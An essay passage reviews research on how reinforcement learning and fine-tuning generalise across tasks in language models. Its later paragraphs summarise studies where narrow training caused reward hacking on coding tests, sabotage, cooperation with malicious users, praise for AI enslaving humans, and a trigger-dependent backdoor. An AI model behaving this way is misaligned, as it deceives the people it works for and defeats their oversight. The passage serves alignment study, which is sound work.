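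The most encouraging evidence is in Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of one Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned from rewards for correct answers, and others imitated a stronger model's solutions. The reward-trained copy also improved outside mathematics, from 43% to 58% on graduate-level science questions and from 30% to 41% on a coding test. Its score for following instructions barely changed, from 69% to 70%, while the copy that imitated long worked solutions fell to 42%.

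Some of these gains may overstate how much the model learned from mathematics. Its score on a planning test rose from 11% to 65%, but the imitating copies improved just as much. The original model had not been trained to answer questions, so any such training might have helped it show what it could already do.

The evidence is less favourable for models that had already learned to answer questions. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available reward-trained models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects the models had practised and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points on both.

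These models differed in many ways besides the subject they were trained on, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that require specialist knowledge. None improved significantly across the subjects it had not been trained on. Training on mathematics helped with code, which demands similar step-by-step logic, but neither subject helped with law, medicine or finance. The gap between the subjects a model was trained on and those it was not also grew during training before levelling off, so more training of the same kind did not make the benefits more general.

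Other studies differ on which subjects help each other. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that practice on algorithmic puzzles raised scores by 29% in algebra and 22% in geometry. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9% to 21% but cut its coding score from 67% to 30%. The coding score may have fallen so far because the model stopped writing its answers in the form the test required, but that would be no better for its users. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics improved performance in every other subject tested, while training on the other subjects left mathematics performance unchanged or slightly worse. Transfer evidently depends on the starting model and on both subjects, so a good result for one pair is weak evidence about another.

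An average score also cannot show why a skill fails to carry over. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, designed a task that can. They gave a model an output and the code of a function that changes one string of digits into another, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. Suppose the function replaces every digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 13. The first digit must be 1 or 6 and the second must be 3 or 8, so the possible inputs are 13, 18, 63 and 68. Working backwards like this takes one step per digit, whereas trying every possible input means checking 100 strings for two digits and a million for six.

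After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of problems with new functions of the same kind, and worked backwards in 85% of them. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder, for instance by lengthening the outputs and asking for more answers. On the three hardest sets, the model worked backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of space. When the function also changed the length of the string, the model's accuracy fell to 6%.

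The model had learned a good method and then abandoned it when the problems became less familiar. An AI that makes consistent trade-offs in training could fail in the same way, following a sound procedure on ordinary decisions and dropping it on difficult ones. The usual explanations for poor transfer do not fit the model's failure, since it could use the method and had not cheated in training. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) found a more familiar problem on two other mathematical tasks, which was that rewards often raised scores by reinforcing superficial shortcuts.

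Pang and Wang also found a partial remedy, which was to replace half of the training problems with ones that had a single correct answer. These were less like the difficult test problems, which asked for several answers, but working backwards succeeded on them more reliably. After training on the new mixture, the model worked backwards almost twice as often on the harder problems and was much more accurate. Choosing training tasks on which a sound method clearly succeeds may therefore matter more than choosing tasks that resemble the eventual use.

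Many of the decisions people want help with have no answer that a program can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that a model will decide equally well about a family's budget or a hospital's priorities.

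Part of the gap may come from what developers reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared rewards from a program that checks answers with rewards from a model trained to judge their quality. The checking program produced limited gains on open-ended tasks whatever the training questions were. The judging model produced larger gains, especially when the training questions were also open-ended. Training with it on ordinary chat questions improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. But a model trained this way also learns the judging model's standards, including any inconsistencies in them.

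A program can often check whether answers are consistent even when nobody knows the right answer. The artificial trader in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* used such a check to penalise inconsistent prices. But a model might also earn a reward for consistency by following an empty rule, such as valuing every hour of someone's time at $1.

### Broad changes that do not make a model coherent

Training a language model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour far beyond that task. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of economic games. They had solved the games for two kinds of player, one that cared only about its own payoff and one that also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

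The two resulting models behaved differently in settings the games had not covered. Both models' answers favoured self-driving cars that save as many lives as possible. But the self-interested model's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when its own family would be the passengers, while the moral model's answer stayed the same whoever was inside. As sellers in a simulated market, both changed their prices less than the original GPT-4o when the researchers switched from instructions that hinted at collusion to ones that stressed competition. In this case, a broad change in the models' apparent preferences came with somewhat steadier behaviour.

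Emergent misalignment is a broad, unintended change in a model's behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and praise for the idea of AI enslaving humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original model almost never did.

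When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not become harmful elsewhere, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the harm. The model that did become harmful seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write bad code, and then acted like that assistant in other conversations.

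Training can change a model's behaviour in a new domain without making it coherent there. Such a change alone therefore doesn't show that training shapes a single set of preferences, in which changing one part changes the rest. Suppose a model always gives honest financial advice, but after training on flawed code it gives dishonest advice one time in five. Its behaviour has changed in a new domain, and its answers to the same question, which used to agree, now conflict.

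Similarly, a person in a bad mood may be rude at work, at home and in shops. His disposition has changed broadly, but it doesn't follow that his prices agree with his choices, or that he would pay as much for a mug as he would ask for it. Someone would have to test him for those anomalies, and the same applies to a model. Betley and colleagues counted harmful answers, which measures well how far the change had spread but doesn't test whether one set of preferences could explain the model's choices.

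The changed disposition can also depend on context. Betley and colleagues trained another version of the model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. That version gave harmful answers to other questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal without it. Its behaviour had spread across subjects but still depended on a detail that should not affect what an agent wants.

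Rewards can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had rewarded neither.

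The researchers then tried to correct this with further training on ordinary conversations, rewarding the model for good behaviour. It behaved well in similar test conversations but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. The correction therefore spread less widely than the bad behaviour, which had appeared well beyond the tasks that rewarded it. More varied safety training worked better.
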